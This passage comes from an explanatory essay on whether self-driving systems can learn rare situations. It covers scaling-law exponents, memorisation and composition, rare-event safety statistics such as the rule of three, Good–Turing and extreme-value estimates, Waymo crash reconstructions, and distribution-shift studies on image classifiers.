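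The rare type appears about pT times, and each appearance moves the relevant weight in the same direction, so the signal grows in proportion to pT.

Common examples move the same weight by accident. In d dimensions, a push of length 1 in a random direction moves it by only about 1/√d. The signs of these movements are random, so their total grows as the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk. After T steps, this noise is about √(T/d).

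Dividing the signal by the noise gives

pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).

To learn the rare type reliably, the network needs this ratio to be at least about 1, which means

T ≥ 1/(d p²).

If d = 100, a type that makes up one example in 10,000 takes a million steps to learn and appears 100 times in those steps. A type ten times rarer takes 100 million steps and appears 1,000 times. So a rarer type appears less often and also has to appear more times before it is learned. This is the main difference from Feldman's model, where one appearance can be enough.

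The next step is to find how the total error falls as data accumulate. Number the rare types from most to least common, and let the frequency of the i-th be proportional to 1/i^b, where b is greater than 1. A smaller b means a heavier tail. If the network has learned the types up to rank i, its remaining error ε is the combined frequency of all the later ones, which is proportional to i^(1−b). Solving for i gives i ∝ ε^(−1/(b−1)). The type at the boundary therefore has frequency

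p ∝ i^(−b) ∝ ε^(b/(b−1)).

Putting this into T = 1/(d p²) gives

T ∝ 1/(d ε^(2b/(b−1))), and so ε ∝ T^(−(b−1)/(2b)) when d is fixed.

Error falls as the amount of data to the power −a, where a = (b−1)/(2b) is called the *scaling exponent*. With b = 2, the exponent is 1/4, so halving the error takes 2⁴ = 16 times as much data. With b = 1.25, the exponent is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, so halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much. At the classical rate that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use for comparison, the exponent is 1, so doubling the data halves the error.

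Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that collecting more driving data without choosing it carefully brings diminishing returns, but they do not conclude that end-to-end learning cannot work. They end by referring readers to Meteor, Mobileye's own tool for getting around the problem, so the company has a commercial interest in their conclusion.

### How much depends on the noise

Without the coin-flip labels, the exponent doubles. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model learns a pattern after seeing it a fixed number of times. After D examples, the model has still not learned the patterns with a frequency below roughly 1/D, and the error falls with exponent (b−1)/b. The exponent is the same whether the fixed number is one or fifty.

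*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for SGD itself, in a one-layer classifier with many classes. The classifier learns more frequent classes first, and the time it needs for each class is proportional to 1/p, not 1/p². The loss again falls with exponent (b−1)/b. The proof requires the classes to be nearly unrelated and the variation within each class to be small. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The proof requires a smaller learning rate for longer runs, so the number of examples needed may grow faster than the exponent suggests.

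| Tail parameter b | Exponent without label noise | Data needed to halve the error | Exponent with Mobileye's noise | Data needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 0.25 | 16 times |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 32 times | 0.1 | 1,024 times |

Heavy tails slow learning in both columns, with or without Mobileye's assumptions. Those assumptions make learning slower still, but there are reasons to doubt that this extra slowdown occurs in real systems.

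One is the number of dimensions, d. Under Mobileye's formula, a type has to appear about 1/(dp) times. If d is 10,000, that is more than once only for types rarer than about one in 10,000. For more common types, the noise doesn't slow learning, and the faster rate applies. Large networks work with thousands of dimensions, although correlations between them can make the effective number much smaller.

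The noise may also not reach the weights that matter. In the ideal set of weights that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe, the hidden units that handle rare types are switched off whenever a common example appears, and they are not adjusted while they are off. Coin-flip labels can therefore disturb these units only before the network has separated rare examples from common ones. How long that takes depends on the whole course of training, so it can't be determined from an estimate of the size of signal and noise. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove nothing about deeper networks, but they conjecture that noise would compound from layer to layer and make the problem worse.

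How quickly a model learns rare cases also depends on the training algorithm. Developers of language models mostly use Adam, which rescales each adjustment so that rarely used weights still move by a useful amount. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a model that predicts the next word from the current one. It compares plain gradient descent with sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient component. Word frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with exponent b close to 1. In that case, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a good solution is almost proportional to vocabulary size. Sign descent needs a number proportional only to the square root of vocabulary size, which makes it about 100 times faster for ordinary vocabularies.

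This advantage is limited to tails as heavy as that of word frequencies. For b above 1, the range that Mobileye's formula covers, sign descent scales worse with vocabulary size than gradient descent does. Kunstner and Bach also leave out the random choice of examples, so their result does not show whether Adam would suppress noise from ambiguous labels. The result does cast doubt on one of Mobileye's illustrations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer b = 2 as a moderate tail like that of natural language, but single words have a much heavier tail. The formula cannot be applied at b = 1, because the exponent would be zero.

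### What the scaling laws of language models show

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their slow rate by citing the "Chinchilla law" for language models, which they say has a measured exponent below 0.1. They calculate that with an exponent of 0.1, cutting an error from 1% to 0.01% would take 10²⁰ times as much data. The arithmetic is right, but the exponent does not come from the Chinchilla law.

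That law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They measured *loss*, a penalty that is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. (Strictly, the models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The fitted formula is

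loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The data exponent is 0.28. The first term, 1.69, is a floor that no model can get below, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), found a data exponent of 0.095, but its formula has no floor, so the exponent describes the decline of the whole loss. This difference alone can account for most of the gap between 0.095 and 0.28. In the Chinchilla formula, if the model is so large that the middle term vanishes, the loss is 2.93 with a billion tokens and 2.34 with ten billion. Fitting a power law to those totals gives an exponent of 0.098, whereas fitting one to only the part above the floor, which falls from 1.24 to 0.65, gives 0.28.

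A goal such as a hundredfold cut in error makes sense only for the part of the error that training can remove. Reaching that goal takes 100^(1/0.28), or about 10⁷, times as much data, instead of 10²⁰ times as much.

Later estimates widen the gap. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and got a data exponent of 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their original fitting procedure had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to training runs on a different collection of web text and got 0.353.

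| Fit | Data exponent | What falls at this rate | Extra data for a hundredfold cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | Whole loss | 10²¹ times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | Loss above the floor | 14 million times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | Loss above the floor | 470,000 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | Loss above the floor | 290,000 times |

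The first row is a purely formal calculation, since the total loss cannot fall a hundredfold when most of it is the floor. The other rows extend the curves far beyond the data they are based on. Hoffmann and colleagues used between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, only a hundredfold range.

Even 290,000 times as much data is out of reach for most purposes, so the correction does not make indiscriminate data collection a practical way to solve rare cases. But it removes the measurement that seemed to confirm Mobileye's noise argument. An exponent of 0.28 fits Mobileye's formula if b is about 2.3 and the noise-free formula if b is about 1.4. Choosing between them would require measuring the tail separately. Kaplan and colleagues trained mostly with Adam, and Hoffmann and colleagues with a variant of it, so neither study measured the plain SGD that Mobileye analyses. Both also report average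 loss over text, not the rate at which a car mishandles rare situations.

### Combining memorised parts

Feldman's argument and Mobileye's both treat rare kinds as separate things to learn, an assumption that matters more than the choice of exponent. In Feldman's argument, the added error comes from subtypes whose labels the rest of the data do not reveal. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow the labels of their rare types to be picked at random, so knowing one doesn't help with another. People evidently do better. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, which leaves little time to meet rare events one by one.

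*Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) analyses a case in which rare parts can be reused. Each example contains a few features out of a very large number, and the correct answer is the sum of those features' values. Suppose two features occur independently, each in one example in 10,000. They occur together in only one in 100 million, so the training data will probably never contain the pair. The model can still get the pair right if it has learned each feature's value separately.

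A model can learn the value of a rare feature from a single example, because most training examples contain at most one rare feature. It learns the values of the common features from the many examples that contain only those. If an example then combines a common feature worth 2 with a rare one, and the answer is 7, the rare feature must be worth 5. Memorising this example, by fitting it exactly, gives the model the right value and lets it generalise to any new combination that includes the rare feature.

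The proof depends on several conditions:

- The answer is a sum of separate contributions, and the model has the same form.
- Features occur independently, and each example contains only a few.
- The model has seen each of the rare features at least once.
- The tail is not too heavy. The feature frequencies must fall with b above 1 if the answers are exact, and with b above 2 if they contain random errors.

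With random errors, each rare feature that the model has seen only once adds its own error to the prediction, so combinations of many such features become less reliable. Even with composition, learning remains slow on ordinary test cases. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound for these cases that shrinks with exponent (b−1)/b, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as without noise.

Zhou and colleagues also tested small nonlinear neural networks. Each input consisted of three images of handwritten digits, and the network had to give their sum. High digits were rare in training, where zero appeared 77,435 times and eight only 955 times. Every test input contained a nine, the rarest digit, mostly in combinations absent from training. Networks that processed each image separately and then combined the results did well. A network that processed all three images together, as if they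 were the colour channels of one picture, did much worse.

In a harder version, the researchers took ten characters from other alphabets, gave them values from 0 to 9, and put each image into the training data once. Each test input contained two of these images together. When the networks were free to memorise, the three designs that handled images separately had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. A strong penalty on large weights prevented full memorisation and raised these losses to between 0.64 and 2.87. The network that mixed the images had a loss of about 23 with or without the penalty. Memorisation therefore helped only the networks that handled the images separately. The test reused the training images, so it measured whether the networks could recombine images they had seen, not whether they could recognise a new drawing of a character seen once.

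Zhou and colleagues identify cases where memorising would do harm, such as when a rare feature is mislabelled or appears by chance alongside a misleading cue. For example, a model that has seen only one yellow raincoat, in front of a bus shelter, may store the wrong association.

For driving, the important condition is that the effects of different features add up. If each of thirty features of a street scene had its own separate effect, a model would need to learn only thirty effects, not a billion combinations. Some rare scenes come close to this. A detector that can recognise pedestrians and lorries has a good chance of recognising a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat beside an overturned lorry. But a model that can recognise stop signs and construction workers separately still has to learn what a worker holding a stop sign means, and how quickly it does so depends on how often that combination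 appears in its data.

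## Do rare events dominate safety risk? The statistical argument

Learning rare cases slowly makes a car dangerous only if those cases cause much of the harm. If encounters with construction workers holding stop signs cause very few injuries, a robotaxi company may prevent more injuries by improving its cars' left turns. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) write that each rare scenario has a tiny probability, yet "collectively the tail dominates the safety risk". They give no measurements to support this, and whether it is true depends on how good the system already is.

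### Adding up the risk

One can calculate the risk of driving by dividing it into kinds of situation and adding up their contributions:

risk per mile = sum over all kinds of (frequency × chance of failure × severity)

Frequency is how many times per mile the car meets that kind of situation. The chance of failure is the share of those encounters that the car mishandles, and severity is the average harm when it does.

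Suppose a car meets one situation per mile (all numbers here are invented). Ordinary traffic makes up 99% of these situations, and the other 1% is split equally among 100,000 rare kinds, so the car meets any particular rare kind once every 10 million miles on average. If every failure does the same harm, we can measure risk by counting failures.

| System | Chance of failure, ordinary | Chance of failure, rare | Ordinary failures per million miles | Rare failures per million miles | Share from rare kinds |
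| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Better in ordinary traffic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 99 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Near perfect in ordinary traffic | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Better at both | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 10 | 9% |

Ordinary traffic causes nine-tenths of the early system's failures, so engineers would gain little by concentrating on rare cases first. Once the car is a hundred times better in ordinary traffic, rare cases cause nine-tenths of the failures, although the car handles them no worse than before. If the car instead becomes a hundred times better at both, ordinary traffic still causes nine-tenths of the failures.

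So the claim that rare cases dominate risk applies to mature systems, and only if they have improved less on rare cases than on common ones. The theory of how models learn rare cases gives some reason to expect this difference. With these frequencies, if all failures are equally harmful, rare situations cause most of the harm once failure is more than 99 times as likely in them as in ordinary ones. If failures in rare situations are ten times as harmful, a ratio of about 10 is enough.

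The answer also depends on how finely someone divides the situations. If an engineer merges the 100,000 rare kinds into ten broad ones, such as "object on the road", the total risk stays the same, but the car meets each of the ten every 1,000 miles, and few people would call them rare. Classifying real incidents raises the same problem. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many robotaxi mishaps, including the trouble Waymo's cars have had with school buses, involve situations too common to count as edge cases, but Koopman's broader definition would include them.

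### What event-free miles can show

To find out which row of the table describes a real car, a company would have to measure each term of the sum, and the most harmful events are the hardest to measure. Koopman compares the task to working out a lottery's payoffs by buying a million tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize in Powerball, an American lottery, are 1 in 292,201,338, so a million tickets would almost certainly not include a grand-prize winner. Yet a $300 million prize would add about a dollar to the average value of each ticket. Koopman estimates that the chance of death in a mile of driving is about the same as the chance of winning the grand prize with three Powerball tickets.

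A company that has seen no deaths in n miles can still put an upper limit on the death rate. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn). When r is 3/n, that chance is e⁻³, or about 5%. A higher rate would make zero deaths even less likely, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

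Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

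Estimating the death rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. The relative error of a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence, so getting within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Less serious harm is easier to study because it is more common. The 2013 rate of reported injuries was 77 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car does no worse.

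When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, so the distance is now within reach. However, the 275 million figure applies only if no one is killed in those miles. It also assumes a constant fatality rate, while companies keep changing their software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a release that had more collisions in simulation than the previous one because it braked earlier. Miles driven with old software are therefore weaker evidence about the new version.

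The human average may also be too easy a standard. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman notes that new cars like Waymo's are much safer than the average car on the road, which is about 12 years old.

By the rule of three, showing that a car fails in fewer than 1% of its encounters with one rare kind of situation takes about 300 encounters without a failure. If that kind of situation occurs once in 10 million miles, this means about 3 billion miles of ordinary driving. The total failure rate over all rare kinds is much easier to estimate, but it doesn't show which kinds engineers need to fix.

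### Estimating how much is still unseen

A self-driving car's safety depends partly on how much danger remains in situations that testing hasn't revealed. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argued that driving, waiting for failures and fixing them might never make a car acceptably safe if surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that there are many kinds and each is rare. Each fix would then remove a kind of surprise that was unlikely to come back anyway. He concluded that a car must also be able to detect when it has met something new and stay safe while uncertain.

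The argument depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compared 100 kinds with 100,000 for a car that meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. A slide in the same talk labels the real world "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". A log of the surprises from a billion miles of testing, which Koopman equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world, would largely settle whether the distribution is heavy-tailed.

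The method is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind never seen before:

chance of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of events seen)

If we remove one event from the log, the rest of the log contains another of its kind unless that kind appeared only once. The share of events whose kind appeared only once is therefore the share that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. That share is a good estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind.

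Koopman's car would encounter about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds, each appears about ten times and probably none appears only once, so the estimate is close to zero. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 appear once and five appear twice, so the estimate is 990/1,000, or 99%, which matches the true figure. A developer could tell the two cases apart without knowing how many kinds there are.

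Real logs would probably fall in between. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 surprises were each the only one of its kind in the log. About 30% of future surprises would then be of new kinds. If engineers perfectly fixed every kind in the log, the distance between surprises would rise from 1 million miles to about 3.3 million, still far short of the roughly 100 million miles between deaths in human driving.

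Applying the estimate to driving requires deciding what counts as a kind of event. If a fallen motorcyclist by day and another at night are different kinds, more events in the log are the only one of their kind, and the estimate rises. The calculation also assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones, so a log from Phoenix is a poor guide to a first winter in a northern city. The estimate also doesn't measure how much harm a new kind of event would cause, only the chance of meeting one.

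### A good average and a certain failure

A car can have a low average failure rate and still get one situation wrong every time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcycle rider lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. This scene is so rare that even if a car always fails on it, the failures add almost nothing to the average error that training tries to reduce, and the average distance between failures may look acceptable. Yet the failure is *reproducible*, meaning that it persists across many variations of the scene.

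Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a car encounters a fallen motorcyclist once per billion miles and always kills the rider, which adds 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. If all other causes add 0.2, the total is 0.3, just over a quarter of the rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. If cars like this drove all of them, annual road deaths would fall from about 32,700 to 9,000, including 3,000 fallen motorcyclists.

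Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider a long average distance between failures to be necessary but not sufficient. They propose averaging the error over many variations of each named scenario, then training the model to reduce the largest of these averages. Giving each scenario its own average keeps a single mislabelled image from dominating the result without hiding a failure that recurs throughout a scenario.

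The risk sum treats 3,000 deaths from one reproducible failure the same as 3,000 deaths from unrelated mistakes, and it isn't obvious that the former are worse. Still, there are practical reasons to look for the reproducible failure separately. Engineers have a better chance of repairing it, and its frequency can change. If the company expands to a city where ten times as many riders fall, deaths from this failure will rise tenfold, an increase that couldn't have been predicted from the good average in the old city. All the cars in a fleet also share the fault, so a single event can affect many of them at once. Koopman gives the example of a power outage that leaves many robotaxis needing remote help at the same time.

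A measure based only on the worst scenario ignores frequency, so a scene that occurs once in a trillion miles could take priority over one that occurs every thousand. It also depends on how someone defines a scenario. Any car that has crashed has a failure rate of 100% in a "scenario" defined by the exact circumstances of that crash. Requiring the failure to persist across variations of the scenario helps, but someone still has to choose the variations.

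These are reasons to use both measures, though engineers from different backgrounds tend to prefer one or the other. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports on a US National Academies committee that studied this difference. One member, Thomas Dietterich, said machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where a mistake could kill someone. The chair, George Pappas, said machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, whereas safety-critical systems call for error rates around one in a billion.

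Waymo has used both kinds of measure. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company estimates average collision rates from simulated deployments and compares them with those of human drivers. It also tests collision avoidance by running the software through more than 13,000 specific scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix and comparing its performance with that of a model of a human driver. Waymo considers neither simulation nor real driving sufficient on its own.

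Scenario tests can estimate the chance of failure in a rare situation without billions of miles of driving, but only if someone thought to include that situation. Waymo chose its scenarios mainly by analysing its own driving data, then checked them against simulated collisions from later road tests. Liu and Feng add that many methods for generating dangerous scenarios can handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

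### Most fatal crashes have ordinary causes

Most road deaths happen for familiar reasons. Kalra and Paddock cite US figures, now more than a decade old, in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. A factor is not necessarily the cause, and some crashes involve more than one. An automated driver doesn't drink or get tired. If it also stops at red lights and stays in its lane, it might prevent a large share of these deaths without learning to handle rare events, such as an aeroplane on the road.

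*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on real crashes. The researchers, all at Waymo, identified 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They kept 72 after excluding crashes with missing records, crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour and crashes involving vehicles unlike Waymo's. An outside engineering firm reconstructed how the vehicles had moved, without knowing what the reconstructions were for.

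The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software in a simulator. They timed the software's approach so that a similar collision would occur unless the software acted to prevent it. The other party took no evasive action. They ran each simulation five times and counted the worst result.

In 52 simulations, the software replaced the *initiator*, the driver whose unexpected move had led to the crash, and avoided every collision. In another 39, it replaced the *responder*, who had to react to someone else's move. It avoided 32 of those collisions (82%) and made four less severe. The other three were unchanged because another vehicle hit the car from behind.

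Careful driving accounted for most of this success. The software avoided all the initiators' crashes without hard braking or sudden steering, for example by stopping at red lights, waiting for a safe gap before a left turn and staying in its lane. It also needed no urgent manoeuvre in 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided as responder. Few of the situations were unusual. The oddest involved a skateboarder holding on to the back of a vehicle as it sped forward.

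A later study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, compared Waymo's software with a simulated human who is never impaired and always watching the danger. It used 16 of the responder conflicts and gave the simulated human the same approach to each conflict as the software. The software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the simulated human prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. Any driver who approached as cautiously as the software and never stopped paying attention would therefore get much of the benefit.

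Evidence from real roads supports the same conclusion. Waymo's driverless cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers.

The reconstructions start from crashes that people had, so they leave out any situation that people handle easily and software does not. This omission matters a great deal for the tail argument. If human drivers nearly always steer round a fallen motorcyclist, the scene will seldom appear in a record of fatal crashes, however badly a robotaxi would handle it. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not cover collisions that the automated system might initiate. Every road was also dry, and the simulated sensors performed at an average level, which excludes unusual failures of perception.

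The reconstructions are therefore good evidence that a system can save many lives by handling ordinary driving well, but they cannot show what would cause the remaining deaths. The fallen-rider example is consistent with both sides of the argument, because those cars prevent almost three-quarters of road deaths and a single rare situation causes a third of the deaths that remain.

### Severity instead of rarity

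A low frequency reduces a situation's contribution to the risk sum, so a rare situation matters only if the car is very likely to fail in it or the harm would be very great. Koopman agrees that risk matters more than frequency. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's examples of rare scenes include pedestrians spilling out of a bus and loose trash in the road. The car could kill someone if it misjudges the pedestrians, but misjudging the trash might only make it stop unnecessarily.

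A company that ranked its problems by expected harm might spend less time collecting unusual scenes and more time reducing impact speed. In one of the four crashes that Waymo's software made less severe, the impact speed fell from 51 to 29 miles per hour, which lowered the estimated risk of serious injury from 29% to 12%. In another, a drop from 39 to 13 miles per hour lowered the estimated risk from 11% to 0.7%. Slower impacts do less harm in many situations, including ones that no engineer has listed. The National Academies committee similarly recommends that a car slow down and gather more information when its uncertainty is high.

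This approach works only if the car's software can reliably estimate its own uncertainty. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident on edge cases, and if the software wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence, this approach won't slow the car. Rarity therefore still matters indirectly, because rare situations are more likely to be poorly learned in training and missed in testing.

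### From near misses to crashes

Serious crashes may be too rare to count, but close calls are much more common. One way to use them is to work out what would have happened if nobody had intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company did this when a test driver took control. Engineers gave a simulator the car's position and speed at that moment, along with its sensor recordings, and ran the same version of the software to see what the car would have done next. They checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of any other road user. If it did, they could also simulate the other road users' reactions, since a driver behind, for example, might have braked.

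Extreme-value theory goes further and estimates the rate of crashes from the pattern of near misses. An analyst could measure the smallest time gap between the car and another road user in each encounter, with a gap of zero meaning a crash. Suppose the analyst keeps only the encounters with a gap below one second, and lets y be the amount by which the gap falls short of a second. If the threshold is extreme enough, then under fairly general conditions the chance that y exceeds a given value is approximately

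(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ controls how quickly more extreme values become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The analyst estimates both numbers from the near misses, then calculates the chance that y reaches one second, which would mean a crash.

The result is very sensitive to ξ. The table assumes 1,000 near misses per million miles and a σ of 0.1 seconds.

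| ξ | Estimated distance between crashes |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 million miles |
| 0.05 | 3.3 million miles |
| 0 | 22 million miles |
| −0.05 | 1 billion miles |
| −0.1 | No crash ever |

With 1,000 near misses, an analyst can estimate ξ only to within about ±0.06. If the estimate is zero, the true value could plausibly be 0.05 or −0.05, and the crash rates for those two values differ by a factor of about 300. With 100,000 near misses, the margin shrinks to about ±0.006, and if σ is known, the crash rates within that margin differ by less than a factor of two. A company with a large fleet would need only 100 million miles to collect that many near misses, and the estimate would not require any crashes.

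The calculation assumes that encounters are roughly independent and that traffic and software stay the same. It also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses. This last assumption is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, because it will have many narrow gaps, fewer very narrow ones and an occasional collision. It is much less plausible for a car that mistakes a fallen motorcyclist for part of the road. That car may keep wide gaps in ordinary traffic for years, then hit the first fallen rider in its path without braking.

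## Experiments on images and language: is the data missing or misused?

A self-driving car that drives into a fallen motorcyclist may have had no similar scene in its training data, or it may have had several and learned the wrong cue from them. More recordings of fallen riders would help in the first case but might not in the second. Investigators can seldom tell from crash records which explanation is right, because nobody retrains the car's software with only one thing changed. Researchers can run that experiment with image classifiers and language models.

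### A new test set from the old source

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. For most of the 2010s, researchers judged progress in image recognition by accuracy on one fixed set of its images, and some suspected that the models had become tuned to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set in the same way as the old one. They took photographs of a similar age from the same website, Flickr, and paid online workers to select those that showed the right object.

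Every model did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best one's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the newest models lost slightly less than the older ones. This is evidence against the idea that tuning to the old test caused the drop, because the newest models came after years of such tuning and should then have lost the most.

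The choice of photographs turned out to matter much more. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool, all correctly labelled, that differed in how readily the workers had recognised the object:

| Average share of workers who picked each photograph | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
| --- | --- |
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

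The headline result came from the 73% set, which was meant to match the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that it did not quite match. Only about ten workers scored each photograph, so an unclear picture could get a high score by luck, and the new pool contained more unclear pictures than ImageNet did. Measuring the scores again and correcting for this left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

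So most of the drop came from slightly harder pictures. A driving company faces the same problem when its labellers discard blurred or half-hidden pedestrians, because the test score can rise by several points even though the detector hasn't changed.

### When better scores carry over

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same regularity under larger changes. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy in its training conditions against its accuracy in new conditions, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. On many of these tests, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line once the researchers stretched the scale near 0% and 100%. For the satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation.

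This helps developers, because work on ordinary accuracy also improves accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. But more data from the same source moved a model along the line, not above it. The gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar conditions therefore shrinks only as fast as ordinary accuracy improves.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In one test, models had to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that were all about 95% accurate on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new one. Underspecification would produce such a spread. Strong random alterations to the training images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

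### Where the line breaks

On some real datasets the relation even reverses. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where improving accuracy in familiar conditions eventually reduced accuracy in new ones. In those cases, a developer who picks the model with the best score in familiar conditions would reject the best model for the new conditions. Chou and colleagues saw something similar in publicly released ImageNet networks that come in an older and a newer version. The newer version always scores higher on ImageNet, but for some designs the older one was better when reused for other classes.

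*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes networks that learned to read digits whose colour usually matched the answer. When some training labels were wrong and the networks trained until they fitted every label, those with higher ordinary accuracy did worse in the new setting. With clean labels, or with training stopped early, higher ordinary accuracy again went with better results in the new setting. Fitting every example can help a model with genuinely rare cases, as Feldman argued, but in this experiment, with some labels wrong, it did harm.

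An average can also hide a reversal. Suppose model A beats model B on ordinary tests, and a hospital then tries both on new patients. For three-quarters of the patients, A is right 80% of the time and B 82%. For the other quarter, A is right 90% of the time and B 70%. Overall, A is more accurate, at 82.5% to B's 79%, although B is more accurate for the larger group.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for such hidden groups. They trained 1,800 networks on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across the whole test set, the correlation between accuracy on familiar X-rays and accuracy on unfamiliar ones was 0.86. They then used an algorithm to select images that would make this correlation as low as possible, and it found a subset of 55,000,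 more than three-quarters of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Networks that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions around the lungs or an enlarged central chest.

An algorithm that searches for a bad subset will tend to find one, so Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks. They measured the correlation on networks not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal was much smaller in other datasets. In PACS, the benchmark of photographs, cartoons and other styles, the largest clearly reversed subset had 250 of 3,929 pictures.

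A correlation shows the direction of a trend but not its size, so −0.60 could reflect a loss of well under one percentage point. The experiment also can't show how often a hospital will see this mix of patients. In the conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues say only that pooling "can" produce the line, whereas in the preprint they say it often does.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues more broadly that many popular benchmarks show the line because they leave out the change they are supposed to test, in which a shortcut stops working. That would also help explain why plain training has been so hard to beat on them.

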